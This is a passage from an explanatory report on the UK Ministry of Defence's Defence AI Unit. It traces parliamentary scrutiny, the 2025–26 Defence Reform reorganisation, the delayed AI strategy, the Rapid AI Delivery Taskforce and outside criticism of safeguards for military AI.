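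This answer was reasonably clear, but Lincoln, to whom the unit reported, added that the DAU was responsible for "championing, integrating and delivering coherence" across the organisation. That differed from the department's 2022 strategy, in which championing AI was the DAIC's job and the two bodies managed coherence together. He may have confused the two names, or the unit's role may have grown.

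John Spellar, a Labour MP, pointed out that AI could only be a small part of Lincoln's job and asked who was driving the work. Lincoln described a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the centre set policy and standards and each large organisation delivered what it needed. He also chaired a group on AI delivery, and the committees that approve equipment had to ask why any programme was not ready to use AI. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, defended some central control, saying the MOD did not want to pay for the same cloud services many times over. But he admitted that commands were often tempted to buy their own because it was quicker.

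The general election of July 2024 interrupted the inquiry, and the full Defence Committee published the findings on 10 January 2025 as *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. The MPs agreed that the say-do gap was real and that the department still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". They thought the 2022 strategy had the right aims but no clear action plans or measures of progress. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told them that an implementation plan existed but that the MOD had not published it.

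Some of the critics, such as Palantir and Faculty AI, sell AI to governments and would gain if the MOD bought more of it. Other evidence does not depend on their claims. The strategy had given every command six months to respond, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The MOD had also missed its target of providing cloud services for secret material by the end of 2022. The DAU was supposed to lead a refresh of the strategy after two years, but in January 2025 the committee found no sign that the new government meant to revise or replace it. The election may explain some of the delay.

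The committee found that responsibility for AI was "diffuse". The head of the DAIC was a one-star officer, equivalent to an Army brigadier, and some witnesses did not know where the centre was or whether it had premises. Two engineering companies, KBR and Frazer-Nash, wanted a named senior official to coordinate the work. Air Marshal Edward Stringer feared that an official responsible only for AI would produce conferences and abstract talk, and preferred to give the job to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

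The committee largely sided with Stringer. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI, that Strategic Command keep the services' systems compatible, and that the DAIC have its own building. It proposed no change to the DAU, which makes sense if the main problem was delivery. But it did not say how a policy unit that reported to a civil servant would work with a military chief in charge of adoption.

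The Defence Committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The MOD later referred readers to the reply for details of its work on AI training and guidance, but in October MOD organisations still said their biggest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people.

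## The unit's place after the reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

The MOD published the responsible officers' findings in October 2025, six months into a reorganisation of the whole department that ministers called Defence Reform. The DAU kept its name and apparently its job, but almost every body it worked with moved to a new part of the department, and it is no longer clear who is in charge of the unit.

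### Four areas in place of the old structure

The reforms began on 1 April 2025. According to the ministerial statement that UK Parliament published that day, they divided the MOD into four areas:

- The Department of State, under the Permanent Secretary, sets policy and strategic direction.
- The Military Strategic Headquarters, under the Chief of the Defence Staff, designs and commands the armed forces. The heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force now take orders from the Chief, which was not the case before.
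- The National Armaments Director Group buys and supports equipment. Dstl, Defence Digital and the procurement body DE&S all belong to it.
- The Defence Nuclear Enterprise, under the Chief of Defence Nuclear, looks after the nuclear deterrent.

The four leaders, known as the Quad, each have a budget. The National Armaments Director holds the money for investment, and the military headquarters holds the money for operations and for keeping the forces ready. This could help a policy unit with no project funds, because it has fewer senior people to persuade. But the two leaders who control most of the spending on AI are the Permanent Secretary's equals in the Quad. The Permanent Secretary's main power over them comes from delegating their budgets and answering to Parliament for the money.

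The delegated model has survived the reorganisation. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), issued in July, the areas and military commands still deliver most of the department's work, within priorities and standards set at the centre. A board with members from all the areas tries to settle matters that cross boundaries. If the board can't settle a matter, it goes to the board of the area concerned and finally to the Executive Committee, where the Quad sit. A dispute over an AI rule would presumably take the same route.

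This accounting document is the best official guide to the new structure. When the reforms began, the MOD marked its older public guide, *How Defence Works* (2015), as out of date and promised a replacement "in due course".

### Where the DAU and its partners now sit

In its October 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence described the DAU as "the AI policy and strategy team in the Department of State". No available public document names the official it reports to. In 2022 it worked for the Second Permanent Secretary, a post that ministers did not mention when they set out the new structure. They listed four directors general under the Permanent Secretary, for strategy and transformation, people, policy, and finance.

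The first of these is the most likely candidate. By December 2025 the Director General for Transformation was expected to chair the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the Second Permanent Secretary had chaired before. JSP 936 belonged to a Director General for Delivery and Strategy, and judging by the title, the closest successor to that post is the Director General for strategy and transformation. However, the head of the DAU also runs science and technology policy, so the unit could instead answer to the Chief Scientific Adviser.

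Under JSP 936 as published in 2024, the Second Permanent Secretary approves AI projects with the most serious ethical risks and receives every organisation's annual statement. Outsiders cannot tell whether somebody still holds that post or somebody else has taken over its duties.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) is harder to place because its official page describes a structure that no longer exists. The page still lists Defence Digital "as part of Strategic Command", although Defence Digital has moved and Strategic Command has a new name. It also names DE&S's Future Capability Group as a partner and directs inventors to the Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds new ideas. According to UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, the accelerator became part of UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) on 1 July 2025, along with DE&S's Future Capability Innovation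 team, which is apparently the Future Capability Group under a later name.

UKDI is in the National Armaments Director Group, like Dstl, DE&S and Defence Digital. The DAIC is therefore probably there too, though no official page confirms it. If so, the centre's parent organisations now have a common superior who can settle their disagreements, which they lacked in 2022.

| Body | Position in 2022 | Position after the reforms |
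|---|---|---|
| DAU | Head Office, working for the Second Permanent Secretary | Department of State, superior not published |
| DAIC | Led by Defence Digital, Dstl and DE&S | Probably the National Armaments Director Group |
| Defence Digital | Strategic Command | National Armaments Director Group |
| Dstl | Agency of the MOD | Still an agency, in the National Armaments Director Group |
| DE&S's Future Capability team | DE&S | UKDI, in the National Armaments Director Group |
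| Strategic Command | A separate command | Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, under the Military Strategic Headquarters |

Ministers renamed Strategic Command on the day they launched UKDI. In a statement on UK Parliament's website, they said the new title reflected its leadership of cyber operations, and that the MOD and its government partners had dealt with more than 90,000 attacks on military networks in two years. The command is also responsible for intelligence, special forces and the headquarters that runs overseas operations.

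The command's loss of Defence Digital matters more for AI than its change of name, because Defence Digital could help it connect AI systems across the five domains. The Military Strategic Headquarters now has the general task of integrating the forces across those domains. Ministers did not say who had taken over the command's detailed work with military users on responsible AI.

UKDI is another large budget holder, with at least £400 million a year to find new technology and get it into service. The MOD planned to have it fully operational by July 2026. The DAU now has to get UKDI to follow its rules, even though UKDI's purpose is to do this work quickly.

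### The panel meeting of December 2025

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) provide the closest public view of the DAU at work under the new structure. They cover a 90-minute meeting on 3 December, the panel's eleventh since 2021 and its first since February. Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the meeting in place of the Director General for Transformation. Chris Moore-Bick, the head of the DAU, told members that the main reforms were in place but that officials were still working out the details, including who would chair the panel in future.

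Moore-Bick then described "emerging thinking" on the need to refresh the department's approach to AI. He cited the speed of technical change since 2022, including the release of ChatGPT, and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which had called for more use of AI. He wanted to reaffirm the ethical principles and look for ways to strengthen the policy, and suggested resilience and clearer governance as possible areas.

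Members gave a good deal of advice, which the minutes do not attribute. They wanted the new text to cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and cyber security, and to define AI narrowly enough that suppliers could not apply the label to ordinary software. They also wanted case studies showing who, besides the responsible officers, makes decisions. Some advice would encourage adoption, such as the suggestion to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. But members also thought that people working with a machine need a real way to disagree with it.

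The second half of the meeting was about software that helps commanders make decisions. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that such a system may, for example, mistake a civilian for a fighter, but that harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Protection therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore what they see. Members replied that software used long before anyone selects a target can also influence that choice without anyone noticing. They suggested that future doctrine consider how to trace the AI systems behind many small decisions, and how people had checked them.

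The DAU left the meeting with one formal task, which was to plan regular meetings. Members had asked to meet more often so they could help shape policy. The unit seems both to serve as the panel's secretariat and to write the policy under discussion, and members were to send it any further thoughts on the text. These are normal duties for a policy team, but a ten-month gap during the department's largest reorganisation in decades suggests that the panel was not a high priority.

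### The overdue strategy

The refresh that Moore-Bick described was already about eighteen months late, and ministers were still relying on the old Defence AI Strategy. When an MP asked about the US military's use of the chatbot Grok, the defence minister Luke Pollard pointed to that strategy, according to the UK Defence Journal.

On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and all four members of the Quad promised a "new Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in a letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Each area would respond with its own detailed plans. The head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton (2026), said the same day in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that the new approach would come out "later in the year". Neither it nor a revised policy on responsible AI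 seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A change of government may explain some of the delay, although the refresh was already two years overdue before any of the new ministers arrived. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a survey by a group critical of armed drones, Healey resigned over the summer and the MOD had two more Defence Secretaries, Dan Jarvis and then Wes Streeting. Andy Burnham also replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new ministers would reasonably want to read the strategy before endorsing it.

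The June letter partly fills the gap. It lists 22 actions, such as giving staff access to the most advanced AI models at every level of secrecy and adding AI to civil servants' annual objectives. Only one, which encourages everyone to take AI training within a year, has a clear deadline. The Defence Committee had found a similar weakness in the old strategy. The signatories promised to say later what they would do and by when.

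One of the 22 actions is to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". The department already had five principles and a long directive, so this could mean a light revision, a replacement or something in between. The signatories put it last under "People and Culture", not "Policy and Doctrine", and did not say who would write it. The DAU is the obvious candidate to write it, since it was already working on the subject in December, but the letter does not mention the unit.

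The plan for the new strategy also repeats the 2022 method of asking each part of the department to respond, which worked poorly. The department now has four areas with clearer leaders, so it may do better this time. Publishing the responses would help.

### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

The letter coincided with the launch of a new delivery body, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, it reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, the government's spending plan for equipment and other military programmes. This goes some way towards meeting the Defence Committee's earlier recommendation that the Chief lead the forces' adoption of AI.

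The taskforce began with four problems: combining intelligence from many sources, mapping the radio and radar signals around a force, automating parts of military planning, and controlling swarms of drones. Knighton admitted that most of these should not be especially hard and that the technology already existed. He blamed the department's processes, so he gave the taskforce permission to hire outside the normal system, sign contracts without several layers of approval and take problems straight to senior leaders.

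The 2022 strategy called for the DAIC to have similar "policy freedoms", and Knighton used the same phrase about the taskforce. He said these freedoms, together with "clear policy assurance", had already sped up work on AI models for detecting objects under the sea. He gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how much difference the freedoms and assurance made. The taskforce works with the DAIC, but it has the money, the military sponsor and the short list of problems that witnesses said the DAIC lacked.

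The taskforce's effect on the DAU depends on which rules it is exempt from. In the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, ministers said that it had "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" but would also work within strict policies and assurance processes. These statements are compatible if the exemptions cover hiring and buying while JSP 936 still applies in full. However, the government has not published a list of the exemptions, and "procedural" could cover more than hiring and buying.

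Suppose the taskforce wants software that lets a swarm of drones divide up a search area and flag possible targets. It could hire engineers and sign a contract quickly. If JSP 936 applies and the ethical risk is high enough, the DAU would still be involved. The unit would be advising on a project that the head of the armed forces had personally sponsored and the prime minister had launched. It could recommend a delay, but it would need the support of a senior civilian.

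The taskforce would also need a RAISO. The 17 organisations that the MOD listed in October 2025 as having one include the three services and the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, but not the Military Strategic Headquarters, UKDI or Defence Digital. The MOD may have appointed more officers since then, or an officer elsewhere may cover the taskforce. If not, no one is clearly accountable for the compliance of the department's fastest AI projects.

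Ministers also announced an AI Expert Advisory Group, which would build on the ethics panel and include members with technical, ethical and operational expertise. Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, was to help set it up. It is unclear whether the panel will continue alongside the group. Because the group would also advise on delivery, it might have more influence than the panel, which went ten months without meeting, but it might spend less of its time on ethics.

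The MOD's official page for the taskforce lists five related organisations but not the DAU. It also gives the DAIC's name as the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", which sounds like a blend of the two bodies' names. The department has announced no merger, and Knighton was still using the old name in June, so the new name is more likely to be a mistake or a wider title for the DAIC than a sign of a merger. The panel minutes of December 2025 are the latest dated public record to mention the DAU, so its position a year later is partly inferred.

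### Who controls the money and the rules

The government's spending plans put most of the new money well outside the unit's part of the department. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), a minister's written answer of 17 July, lists more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, £1.8 billion for a network linking sensors to weapons, and £1.6 billion for UKDI. Drone Wars UK counts another £5 billion or more for military AI systems, a total the minister did not give. Either way, the number of projects that need an ethical risk rating will probably rise sharply, and the responsible officers were already short of qualified staff in 2025.

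Another MOD team, the Defence Industrial Strategy team, has been reviewing some of the rules. In February 2026 it asked companies and others for evidence in the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). The call for evidence does not mention the DAU. The team mainly wanted to hear about safety and operating rules, which had never been the unit's responsibility. But it also invited examples of any other "process, policy or regulation that add time and/or cost", so a company could have used the review to complain about JSP 936.

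The team's stated aim was a system "as permissive and simple as possible" that would let industry deliver quickly, while recognising the need for safety. Most of its six questions were about burdens, obstacles and ways to speed things up, and none was directly about whether a rule was too weak. Respondents who sell drones have little reason to volunteer that a test is too easy, so someone in the department has to make that argument, even though it is reasonable to ask companies what slows them down and some of the rules may well be outdated. The DAU would be a natural choice, at least on ethics.

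The call for evidence gives another definition of autonomy, covering systems that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making". This is much broader than the 2017 definition and does not mention the high-level goals in JSP 936. A definition for a review need not match one for a directive, but two teams in the department were describing autonomy differently eight years after the Lords complained about the MOD's wording.

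### Criticism in autumn 2026

That autumn, outside critics argued that safeguards were falling behind adoption. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) accepted that AI could give the forces an advantage, but wanted mandatory testing and more openness about how the MOD uses it. They pointed to two agreements that the new government had made within a month. One, with Ukraine, lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data, and the other extends its work on AI and autonomy with the United States. They worried that dependence on American technology would bring new risks. They also cited reports that an AI system, possibly using old data, had identified a school in Iran as a target, and that the people checking it had missed the error before a US strike.

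That case concerns another country's forces and the facts are disputed, but it resembles the danger Blanchard had described to the ethics panel. Two of the taskforce's four problems, intelligence and planning, also involve software of the same general kind. JSP 936 already requires some of the testing Cole and Wilkinson want. Their case for openness is stronger, because the MOD has published little about its ethical risk ratings. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) likewise criticised secrecy, weak safeguards and the department's reliance on private contractors.

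In November a freedom of information request revealed that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. This finding concerns office work and does not show whether the department tracks AI in weapons. It is consistent with the exemption in JSP 936 for low-risk office assistants. A central record of every paragraph drafted with a chatbot would be expensive and probably of little use.

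Policy documents are not always low-risk, however. An official might use AI to summarise the evidence for a rule on autonomous weapons, miss an error and pass it on to a minister. In its answer, the MOD relies on that official to catch the error, at a time when its leaders are urging all staff to use AI more. The ethics panel had suggested a year earlier that the MOD look at how to trace AI's part in military decisions. Tracing AI's part is also a problem in the offices where officials write the rules, including the DAU.
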